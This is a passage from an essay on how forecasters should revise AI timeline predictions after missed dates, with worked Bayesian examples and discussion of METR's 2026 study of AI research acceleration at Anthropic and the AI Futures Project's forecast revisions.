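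Davidson's rule fails for forecasters who are confident of an end point. Suppose someone is certain that AGI needs more than 10²⁰ FLOP and 90% sure that it needs no more than 10⁴⁰. If each tenfold increase counts as a trial, the rule puts more than half of the probability below 10²³. Its tail is so long that only a very high chance of AGI at the start can leave just 10% beyond 10⁴⁰. In such cases, Davidson recommends a curve that gives every tenfold increase the same probability.

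The method's most serious limitation, which he built in deliberately, is that it uses the fact that AGI has not arrived but ignores everything AI can already do. In 2021 he calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his 8% chance for 2036 should fall to 4.6%. Most of that fall comes from the shorter window, because 8% spread evenly over sixteen years leaves 5.5% for the last eleven. Only the remaining 0.9 percentage points come from updating on the additional years without AGI.

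AGI by Davidson's definition did not arrive by 2025, yet in January 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland both had median forecasts for AGI less than ten years away. They had watched AI become able to do much of the work of a software engineer, and that evidence far outweighs five more years without AGI. Davidson says his method is not useful when people can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is moving. It is better suited to a capability that might arrive without visible warning, and to checking claims that a long wait proves AI is far off.

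### Moving the date and keeping the model

A common mistake after a missed date is to set a later one while staying just as confident in the model that produced the first. This mistake is hard to notice because the new date can follow correctly from the model.

Suppose Erin has a model in which a milestone's arrival time is normally distributed, with a mean of about four years and a standard deviation of one year. She is 80% confident in the model and gives the other 20% to the heavy-tailed forecast with the same median. Years pass, and the milestone does not arrive.

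| Quiet years | Confidence in her model | Median further wait if her model is right | Median further wait, allowing for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 4 years | 4 years |
| 2 | 85% | 2 years | 2.1 years |
| 4 | 80% | 8 months | 10 months |
| 5 | 59% | 5 months | 10 months |
| 6 | 19% | 3 months | 6 years |

Two years without the milestone make her more confident in her model, because it gave that outcome a 98% chance and the heavy-tailed forecast gave it only two in three. When the median date passes, her confidence is back where it started, since both forecasts had the same median. After that it falls sharply. By the sixth year, her model had given so long a wait only about a 2% chance, compared with 40% under the heavy-tailed forecast.

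If Erin never revised her confidence, she would follow the third column and say after six years that the milestone was three months away. Her expected wait would get shorter each time the model failed. A sensible forecast after those six years has a median wait of about six more.

Experts behave somewhat like this. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked political experts for probabilities in advance, then compared how far they changed their minds with how far Bayes' rule said they should. According to Collins's summary in *Expert Political Judgment*, "foxes", who draw on many ideas, moved about 59% as far as they should have after a surprise. "Hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, moved only 19% as far, and in some exercises they moved the wrong way. At that rate, a hedgehog who should have cut the weight on the fast view from 30% to 15% would have cut it to about 27%.

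Before each date, Erin could write down how likely a miss is under her model and under the best alternative. She would then know in advance how much a miss should lower her confidence in the model, and she would find it harder to decide afterwards that the model had never implied the date.

### Dropping the model after one miss

The opposite mistake is to treat a single miss as a refutation. In the earlier example, the forecaster's probability for the fast view fell from 30% to 15%. Even at 15%, that view accounts for about two-thirds of the 13% chance she gives to arrival in the next period. If she dropped it, that chance would fall to 5%, and a planner who relied on her would be much less prepared.

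Dropping a model over a missed date is even less reasonable when the date was an upper bound on the speed of progress. Scott Alexander described AI 2027 as having about an 80% chance of being too fast. If superintelligence has not arrived by early 2028, the odds favouring the AI 2027 model over even the most confident sceptic's should fall by no more than a fifth.

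## Finding out why a capability is late

These calculations assume that the forecaster would have known if AI had reached the milestone in time. She might not have, because a company could be keeping the model secret or there might be no test that can detect the capability. Seeing no sign of a capability is evidence against it only to the extent that she would have seen one if it existed.

Take the forecaster who gave 30% weight to a fast view, with a 60% chance of arrival by a certain date, and 70% to a slow view, with a 5% chance. When the date passed without an arrival, her weight on the fast view fell to 15%. Now suppose that if the capability did arrive in time, there is a 40% chance that it is still out of sight. Her chance of seeing nothing is then:

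P(nothing seen | fast view) = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64

P(nothing seen | slow view) = 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.97

The weight on the fast view becomes:

(0.3 × 0.64) / (0.3 × 0.64 + 0.7 × 0.97) ≈ 22%

She should also give a 10% chance that the capability already exists.

| Chance that an existing capability is out of sight | Weight on the fast view after seeing nothing | Chance that the capability already exists |
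|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 0% |
| 40% | 22% | 10% |
| 80% | 28% | 18% |
| 100% | 30% | 21.5% |

A figure like 40% can come from how long companies hold models back. If they take four months to release a model, and the capability is equally likely to have arrived at any time in the past ten months, there is a 40% chance that it arrived too recently for outsiders to know about it.

Most of the remaining update comes later. If six more months pass without the capability appearing, and the chance that a model from before the deadline is still hidden drops to 10%, the weight on the fast view should fall to 17%. A forecaster who instead keeps raising her estimate of the chance of concealment can defend any forecast indefinitely, so she should set that estimate before the deadline and state when it will expire.

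### What would separate the explanations

A capability can seem late for at least six reasons, and several can apply at once.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | What it does to a forecast of technical progress |
|---|---|---|
| Technical progress is slower | The best internal models also fail, although staff want them to succeed | Counts against it in full |
| A company has the model but has not released it | Internal scores are well ahead of released models' scores | Little, until the usual release delay has passed |
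| A company or government has deliberately slowed development | A dated announcement or law, and training runs that start late | Little, for the months affected |
| The test is saturated or too slow | Scores bunch near the maximum, or results come out after newer models do | Little, until there is a better test |
| The definition has shifted | People agree on the measurements but not on whether AI has reached the milestone | Depends on the original wording |
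| Few people use the capability | A few heavy users get results that most people don't | Little, but it counts against a forecast of economic effects |

The best evidence of a real technical shortfall comes from inside the companies. For example, after METR's autumn study of Anthropic, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people. METR had seen data on the company's unreleased models, and Anthropic's researchers were already using AI heavily, so secrecy and low use can't explain why full automation of AI research had not arrived there by October.

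### METR's study of Anthropic

The same study shows how much outsiders can miss. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. But METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

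The main measurement compared two growth rates on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. This comparison produced the estimate mentioned earlier of a 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old pace. To place an unreleased model on the timeline, METR could use the day it became available to most Anthropic employees.

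Outsiders could already see some of this acceleration, since the estimate was about 1.7 before METR added the newest internal models. But as Mowshowitz explains, someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, without a lasting change of pace. Anthropic's own figures gave this argument some support, because Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend, while Claude Opus 4.7, released later, scored only 1 point above it. The Indian Express reports that three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, drove the acceleration. Their scores made a lasting change more plausible.

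The difference matters to a forecaster because a one-time jump of 5.8 points puts Anthropic about five months ahead at the old pace of 13.6 points a year, while a doubled pace puts it another year ahead every year.

The 1.9 is less certain than its interval implies, because the interval covers only the error in each model's score. METR got values from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how difficulty varies among tasks, and it said most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When it included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR said this figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

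METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks had doubled in speed overall, but allowed that the true factor could be nearer 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Infobae lists METR's own reasons for doubt. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But automating more research tasks could speed up progress further.

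Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. According to KSL, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but readers still have to take much of the conclusion on trust. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

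The study also showed a gap between what Anthropic published and what it believed. In its public risk report in August, the company said that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not doubled its pace. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup. In that version, the company said the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators.

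Someone who had forecast a doubling by August would have concluded from the public version that the forecast had clearly missed, and from the private version that it had come close. METR thought the public report understated the acceleration overall. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

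### Google DeepMind's contrary report

When Google DeepMind assessed itself in an October safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model, it instead found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole and rated the risk from AI speeding up AI research as low for now. The Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026) gives the evidence. The 12 senior managers and specialists DeepMind surveyed said that people were still essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and diagnosing training problems, and Argon solved only about half of an internal test.

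DeepMind also tracked the improvement of its Gemini models with an index built from 92 benchmarks. The index had risen by 0.118 points a month since April 1, about 1.3 times the earlier rate of 0.091, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power.

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that nothing changed. DeepMind had only about half a year of data after April, and METR would not have found DeepMind's central estimate of 1.3 surprising even for Anthropic. The two comparisons also start at different times. If DeepMind had already begun to speed up in late 2025, its "before" period would include some of the faster progress, and the ratio would be too low.

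The companies may differ. But DeepMind's October report is weaker evidence against acceleration than METR's is for some acceleration, because DeepMind was judging itself and relied partly on a small survey. At the end of November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited advances in recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps develop its successors, with faster model development and better performance, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. Either DeepMind's position changed within weeks or he was counting kinds of help that DeepMind had judged too small to matter in October. The October report is therefore not a firm reason to expect slower progress.

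### Pauses and restrictions

Anthropic has postponed its next pretraining run from November 2026 to January 2027. Someone who expected a new capability from that run in May should now expect it in about July, and its absence in May would be almost no evidence about how hard it is to build.

The postponement can explain only about two months of delay, at one company, in capabilities that depend on that run. It can't explain anything that was already overdue in October. Anthropic could also keep developing its three newer models in the meantime. Other large companies supported Amodei's September call for a slowdown, but they could do so without delaying anything, so the start dates of their training runs are better evidence of a delay than their statements.

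A company could also describe a technical problem as a deliberate pause. From outside, a training run delayed because the chips or data aren't ready looks the same as one delayed by choice. A pause is more convincing if the company announces it well before the planned start rather than afterward, and an outside evaluator could check whether the company was otherwise ready to begin.

Government restrictions are easier to identify because laws have public texts and dates. In September, for example, Representative Ro Khanna announced a bill to ban self-improving AI. A forecaster still has to check what a rule restricts. A ban on training delays the capability, while under a ban on release the company still has the capability but outsiders have more trouble seeing it.

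### Tests that stop working

When a test is saturated, a model that has reached the milestone can get the same score as one that is only close. The lack of a result showing the milestone is then about equally likely whether progress is fast or slow, so it should hardly change a forecaster's view of which is true. A saturated test can also create the appearance of progress. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, argued that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration early in the year was real or a statistical artefact.

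Companies have the same problem with their internal tests. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic became less confident that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, because its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to saturate. That was the right response, since its confidence had been based partly on tests that could no longer show a doubling.

Other tests fail because they take too long or depend too much on people. METR's trial with software developers, described earlier, became unreliable as more of them refused to work without AI. METR (2026) thought this probably biased its estimate of the speed-up downwards, because the developers who left were likely to be those whom AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. A low result would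 therefore have been poor evidence that the speed-up was late.

Forecasters can check for these problems by examining the test before the milestone. If models from several companies level off at the same score, the test is more likely to be the cause than a simultaneous slowdown, and a harder version should show differences between the models again.

### The prediction about 90% of code

In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Critics took him to mean code in general and thought the prediction had plainly failed by September, but Amodei did not concede this. Whether it failed depends on whose code counts and what it means for AI to have written it.

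| What the figure counts | Company and date | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged into the company's codebase | Anthropic, mid-2026 | More than 80% |
| Production code | Google DeepMind, autumn 2026 | More than 75% |
| Code changes handed over entirely to an agent | Google DeepMind, September 2026 | 11.9% |

Tom's Hardware reported the Anthropic figure, which came out about nine months after the deadline. AI's share has probably only grown since 2025, so AI is unlikely to have been writing 90% of even Anthropic's merged code by September of that year. The prediction may have been right for some teams on a looser definition that includes throwaway scripts, but it was almost certainly wrong for code in general. AI's share in DeepMind's two figures is either most of the code or about an eighth of the changes, depending on the definition.

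People also disagree about what 90% would mean for productivity. Redwood Research guessed that engineers whose AI wrote 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. A reader objected that if the figure covers only code that engineers commit to a shared project, the guess would hold only if that code had become much worse.

Anthropic's later figures suggest that Redwood was broadly right. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were each producing eight times as much code as before. If they still wrote as much by hand as before, AI would account for 87.5% of the total without having replaced any of their work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Even if the extra code is useful, much of it may be less important than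 what engineers would have written first.

People may stop caring about a milestone like this before AI reaches it. In October 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the company's own 75% figure "meaningless" because AI now influences every piece of code its engineers touch, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. The figure may no longer be useful, but dropping it doesn't settle whether earlier forecasts of it were correct. Forecasters should grade the forecast as originally worded, then say whether they still think it measured the right thing.

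The same confusion is now developing around recursive self-improvement. In October, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was getting onto the "RSI treadmill", while Pichai thought it was "pretty far from the end state". A Gladstone AI report that month found that most of the researchers it interviewed, including some at Anthropic and DeepMind, expected recursive self-improvement within 3 to 12 months. If the term means AI helping researchers build the next model, that was already happening when they were interviewed, but if it means AI designing its successor without people, their forecast could be clearly wrong by October 2027.

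### Capability that few people use

AI can also have a capability for some time before most people notice any effect. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) described this at the end of 2025, when many commentators thought progress was slowing. OpenAI was finding that better models made little difference to the average ChatGPT user, because existing models already answered their questions well. The largest gains were in coding agents, which most journalists and policymakers never used.

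If a forecaster predicted what AI would be able to do, low use neither counts against her forecast nor excuses its failure. To test it, she needs results from people who have a reason to push the models hard. But if she predicted higher productivity or fewer jobs and slow adoption prevented them, her forecast was wrong, and she should revise her view of how quickly organisations change rather than her view of the technology.

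Benchmarks are not enough to show whether caution or technical failure is delaying a capability. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks may not reflect how far companies have automated AI research or what the wider consequences are. DeepMind's record of the share of code changes it hands over entirely to agents is more direct evidence. That share rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, so use was growing quickly from a low level. To find out whether caution or technical failure keeps the share low, DeepMind could hand over a random sample of the remaining changes and see how many the agents get right.

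### Forecasts that assume full technical speed

Because people may deliberately slow AI down, forecasters have reason to say whether they are predicting what will happen or what would happen if nobody held it back. In its August forecasts, the AI Futures Project assumes that progress is as fast as is technically feasible. If companies slow down, a missed date is therefore little evidence against the group's model of the technology.

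The wording needs care because companies are more likely to slow down if progress is fast enough to frighten them. Suppose a forecaster thinks that fast and slow technical progress are equally likely. Without a slowdown, a milestone has a 90% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. If progress is fast, companies have a 50% chance of slowing down enough to miss that date. If it is slow, they don't slow down at all. She could then give three different probabilities for the milestone.

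| Question | Chance of arrival by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| What if companies went at full speed? | 50% |
| What if we look only at cases in which companies don't slow down? | 37% |
| What will actually happen? | 28% |

The middle figure is lower than the first because excluding the slowdowns also excludes half of the cases with fast progress. "Barring a slowdown" could refer to either figure.

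A missed date can also be evidence for or against fast technical progress, depending on whether companies slowed down. If they never did, the chance that progress was fast should drop from 50% to about 5%. If they did, this forecaster should be certain that progress was fast, because in her model only fast progress makes companies slow down. Real companies have other reasons to delay, such as cost or public pressure, so the inference would be weaker in practice.

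A planner who has to be ready for whatever happens needs the 28% forecast, but a government deciding whether to restrict AI needs the 50% forecast, because one that already factors in restrictions would make them look less necessary.

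## Revising the same forecast many times

Forecasters who follow AI closely revise their dates several times a year. A long series of revisions can reveal habits that no single revision would. Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project have published the best-documented series. In 2025 they moved their dates later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier three times in a row.

### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

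Their medians are for three different milestones, and only dates for the same milestone can be compared. They define AGI as AI that can match the best human specialists in almost any kind of mental work. Automated Coder and Superhuman AI Researcher, defined earlier, are less demanding.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
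| July 2025 | AGI | Not given | 2033 |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | Not given |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
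| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Kokotajlo had already moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because Lifland and Jurkovic's work on the gaps between benchmarks and real coding had convinced him, according to a quote from him published by the AI Futures Project. He moved it to the end of 2029 after talking with Greenblatt, and by November he thought events were running somewhat slower than the scenario. Lifland moved his forecast in July after corrections to the group's model and evidence that AI tools had slowed some developers down. He moved it again in November because of early results from a new model.

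That new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), much of the difference came from lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before fully automating coding. One of Lifland's co-authors told a reader of the AI Futures Project blog that his own date had moved less, from about 2027 to 2029. He was eager for real-world data on these speed-ups to compare with the model's predictions.

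In April 2026, both forecasters moved their forecast dates for the Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). METR's record time horizon had just jumped to 12 hours.

The August revision was smaller and also changed the method. The group had been estimating when the Automated Coder would arrive from the time horizon it would need, but nobody knew what that horizon was. Lifland and colleagues added two other guides, company revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2 and guessed that an Automated Coder would correspond to about 20. He expected the excess over 1 to double every five months. For uplift to reach 20, that excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the simplest version of this method gives May 2028.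 The group's full model gave a date a few months earlier, partly because the doubling time shrinks as AI takes over more of the coding.

Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested faster growth. Their estimates of uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 doubled about every two months, or every three and a half after correcting for one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower. With a doubling time of three and a half months, the simple method gives November 2027.

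The November revision was the largest of the year for Lifland, whose median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Lifland and colleagues named METR's study of Anthropic as their biggest single source. METR had guessed that AI caused about 80% of a twofold acceleration, and Lifland's group took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 (2 to the power 0.8 is about 1.7). Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given that speed-up less than a 4% chance in August. The December model had moved the group's dates later largely because it assumed smaller speed-ups, but the first good evidence suggested larger ones.

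The group then tried several ways of forecasting when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, was the median of the existing model's simulations after the group discarded every run that did not show a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026.

This filtering keeps fewer than one in 25 of the runs under Kokotajlo's settings. It is the right procedure if the model is sound and the world happened to follow one of its faster paths, but a result this unlikely is also a reason to doubt the model. If a rival model had given the same result a 20% chance, the odds of the old model against the rival should fall to a fifth of what they were. The group looked for mistakes in the model but reached no strong conclusions, so the group's simpler extrapolations probably deserve more weight than the February date.

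### The pace method

Kokotajlo and Lifland also forecast by grading AI 2027, the detailed, dated scenario they wrote. They measured how fast real progress was compared with the scenario, and if events were roughly on track but slow, they stretched the remaining time to match. This works only if the scenario is specific. Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to come true, but working out a future in detail produces specific hypotheses.

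A pace of 1 means that progress matches the scenario. For example, AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13, or about a fifth as much.

In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 predicted. By August the estimate was 70–90%, depending on which measures the group included and how it combined them. Kokotajlo used 75%.

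The conversion to dates is simple:

real months from the start = scenario months from the start / pace

AI 2027 begins in April 2025. Its takeoff, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence, lasts from the beginning to the end of 2027, or from 21 to 33 months after the forecast begins. At 75% of the forecast pace, the takeoff would start after 28 months, in August 2027, and end after 44 months, in December 2028.

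| Pace | Takeoff starts | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the scenario) | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |

The result depends on which event counts as full coding automation. A superhuman coder appears in March 2027 in the trajectory the group uses for comparison. Stretching the time to that date instead moves the result three months later, to about November 2027.

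Stretching the whole scenario also assumes that the future pace will equal the past one. By August 2026, 16 real months had covered 12 months of the scenario, which left 9 scenario months before the takeoff. At the same pace, those 9 months would take 12, and the takeoff would start in August 2027. It would start in May 2027 at full scenario speed and in February 2028 at half speed. In February 2026, the group expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and adjusting for this moved its takeoff range from late 2027–mid-2029 to mid-2028–mid-2030.

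### Objections to the grading

The overall pace depends on how the grader groups the predictions. The February figure of 58–66% came from averaging within categories first. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, and the group did not want one input to count for nearly half the grade. The reason is sensible, but the choice moves the start of the takeoff by several months.

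A similar problem arises with a single measure, the 80% time horizon. It was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had originally published, which contained an error. A strict grader should use the published curve because readers saw that one, while someone checking whether the underlying model works should use the corrected one.

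The blog Second Thoughts argued that the most important measure, how much AI speeds up AI research, counted for too little in the 65%. The group had graded that measure at only 17% of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that this figure was low mostly because, since writing the scenario, they had lowered their baseline estimate of AI's speed-up in early 2025.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the scenario had the speed-up growing from 1.30 to 1.60, and the best estimate at the end of the forecast period is 1.35. Measured from the original baseline, the speed-up has grown by 0.05, or 17% of the forecast 0.30. But if the true starting level was 1.05, it has grown by the full 0.30.

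The reply answers anyone who thinks AI's contribution grew at a sixth of the expected rate, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because a line with the right slope and a lower start reaches every later level late. The speed-up figure was also the group's own educated guess, whereas companies report their revenue. Revenue was ahead of the scenario in February and moved further ahead in the spring. Naam, however, objects that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than the scenario implied, so a pace based on benchmarks may make the scenario look more accurate than it was.

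A reader of Second Thoughts raised a more basic objection. AI 2027 describes fairly ordinary progress until early 2027 and then an enormous jump, so accurate predictions about the first part don't support the second. The blog's author had made a related point, that people who expect explosive progress and people who expect obstacles make the same predictions until very powerful AI arrives. Lifland disagreed, saying that plenty of earlier evidence would favour one view or the other if people interpreted it carefully, and the author softened the wording.

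The objection is much stronger against the end of the stretched takeoff than against its start. The start requires coding agents to keep improving roughly as they have. The later dates also require AI to help build better AI that then contributes even more to research, and the grades for 2025 could hardly test for this feedback. But Lifland was right that evidence could come early, because METR's study bears directly on whether the feedback has begun.

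### Behind the scenario, then ahead of it

In February, the research speed-up was one of the measures furthest behind AI 2027. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that it was five months ahead. Some of this change must be real acceleration, but the two figures also measure different things.

In AI 2027, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast at the end of 2026. Software research is only part of AI progress, since more computing power also makes models better. If software research accounted for half of AI progress, a multiplier of 1.9 would make overall progress 1.45 times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × 1.9). METR's estimate was for overall progress. On the same assumption, making overall progress 1.7 times as fast would require a software multiplier of 2.4, well above the scenario's 1.9.

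The November figure is also much less certain than "five months ahead" suggests. At the low end of METR's range, AI's own factor would be about 1.2, probably behind the scenario. The estimate covers only one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence for it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the public version was "missing too much", and reports that Cotra, who works at METR, also wanted far more concrete evidence.

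Progress can be ahead of the scenario in research speed-up and behind it in other respects. A forecaster estimating when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive should give the speed-up more weight than SWE-Bench scores, because it is closer to what she is forecasting. The 75% pace was a reasonable summary in August, but it is a poor guide to 2027 if Anthropic really has doubled its research speed.

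Mowshowitz thinks some people have overreacted to METR's study. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and argued that many people now making large revisions should have made them months earlier. In *AI #194* he wrote that there had been "too much updating", only part of which was catching up. A single revision could be both late and too large, so forecasters need a definite standard to tell the two mistakes apart.

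### How much a probability should move

Conservation of expected evidence, described earlier, implies that a well-formed probability has no predictable drift, although it may fall more often than it rises. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin used this in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021) to work out how much a probability should move in total. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero once the answer is known. For a forecaster who uses Bayes' rule correctly, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

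The proof is short. Let p be today's probability and q the next one, so that the expected value of q is p. Then:

expected movement = E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − p²

expected fall in uncertainty = p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)] = E[q²] − p²

The same is true at every later step, so the totals match too. If a forecast starts at 30% and the question ends with a definite answer, the expected total movement should be 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, however many times the forecaster revises it.

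| Path of the probability | Total movement |
|---|---|
| 30%, then 100% | 0.49 |
| 30%, then 0% | 0.09 |
| 30%, then down 5 points at a time to 0% | 0.015 |
| 30%, 60%, 30%, 60%, 30%, 0% | 0.45 |

If one announcement settles the question, the first path happens 30% of the time and the second 70%, so the average movement is 0.21. A forecaster whose forecasts keep following the fourth path is overreacting, because she makes large changes and then reverses them. Too little movement across many questions is a sign of underreaction.

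A mean date works the same way, with variance in place of p(1 − p), because a mean is also an expected value. A median is not an expected value, so it can drift predictably even when the forecaster makes no mistake. Suppose she gives a milestone a 40% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 60% chance of arriving in 2035, and will learn next month which it is. Her median today is 2035. Next month it will be 2027 with 40% probability and 2035 otherwise, so its expected value is late 2031, more than three years earlier than today's median. Her mean is late 2031 today, and its expected value next month is the same.

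As shown earlier, a quiet year usually moves the median date later, by an amount that depends on the shape of the forecast. A series of later medians is therefore not by itself evidence of bias. Mean dates are hard to use for AI because a small chance that a milestone takes centuries can dominate them, and a chance that it never arrives leaves them undefined. It is most practical to track the probability that a fixed milestone arrives by a fixed date.

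### What a handful of revisions can show

Kokotajlo's August forecast gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Comparing the movement in his November revision with the fall in uncertainty can't show whether he overreacted, because the two are always equal after a single revision from a median, where the probability starts at exactly 50%. If he moved to 80%, the movement is 0.3², or 0.09, and uncertainty fell from 0.25 to 0.16, also by 0.09. They would still match if he moved to 99%.

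Later revisions make the test informative. If he went from 50% to 80% and back to 50%, total movement would be 0.18 and uncertainty would not fall, which would suggest overreaction. If he went from 50% to 65% and then 80%, movement would be 0.045 and uncertainty would fall by 0.09, which would suggest he had responded too slowly at first. Neither pattern would prove much in one forecast, because the news itself can reverse or keep favoring the same outcome.

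The direction of past moves gives a rougher test. A forecaster who underreacts is still responding to old news in later revisions, so her moves tend to come in runs in the same direction. Kokotajlo's recorded medians since 2018 moved earlier four times, then later four times, then earlier three times. Eleven coin tosses would form three or fewer runs only about 5% of the time. Without the small move from "2030" to December 2030, which may only reflect rounding, the figure is 9%.

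This is weak evidence of underreaction. Even a correct forecaster's median need not be equally likely to move earlier or later, and some of the shifts to later dates in 2025 are what such a forecaster would produce as time passed without the milestone being reached. The series also switches from AGI to the two other milestones in 2026, and its revisions reflect corrections to models as well as news. Lifland's AGI median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, but he was following the same field and many of the same events, so his record is not an independent test.

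Other forecasters' errors support the same conclusion. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and Todd himself had all expected too little progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months. If forecasters keep missing in one direction and correct only part of the error each time, they are underreacting. But a single acceleration that surprised everyone would produce the same result, and 18 months is too short to rule that out.

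Even clean data would take a long time to show whether a forecaster overreacts. A question that starts at 30% and resolves in one step produces a movement of either 0.09 or 0.49, so results scatter widely around the average of 0.21. It would take about fifty unrelated questions to detect a forecaster who moves a quarter too much. Kokotajlo and Lifland have each published perhaps half a dozen major revisions since April 2025, nearly all on closely related questions, so their record can't show whether they overreact.

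### A routine for revising

A forecaster's revisions are much easier to judge if she answers the same question each time. For example, she might track the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2028 and always state whether her estimate assumes full technical speed. The AI Futures Project settled whether its forecasts make that assumption only in August 2026. Before then, some of its forecasters had assumed no deliberate slowdown, although its documentation implied that they had allowed for one. Part of the difference between its earlier and later dates may therefore come from a change in the question.

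She should write down her reason for each revision when she makes it. Lifland made two large revisions in 2024 and no longer remembers exactly why, so nobody can learn from them now. She should also record routine reviews that changed nothing, since a log of only the dramatic revisions will make her look more excitable than she is.

Deciding the size of an update in advance takes more work. Say that she gives the milestone a 60% chance and chooses a checkpoint for next June: whether an outside evaluator finds that AI has doubled the pace of research at a second company. She thinks this has an 80% chance of happening if the milestone will arrive on time and a 30% chance if it won't. The overall chance of a positive finding is then:

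0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60%

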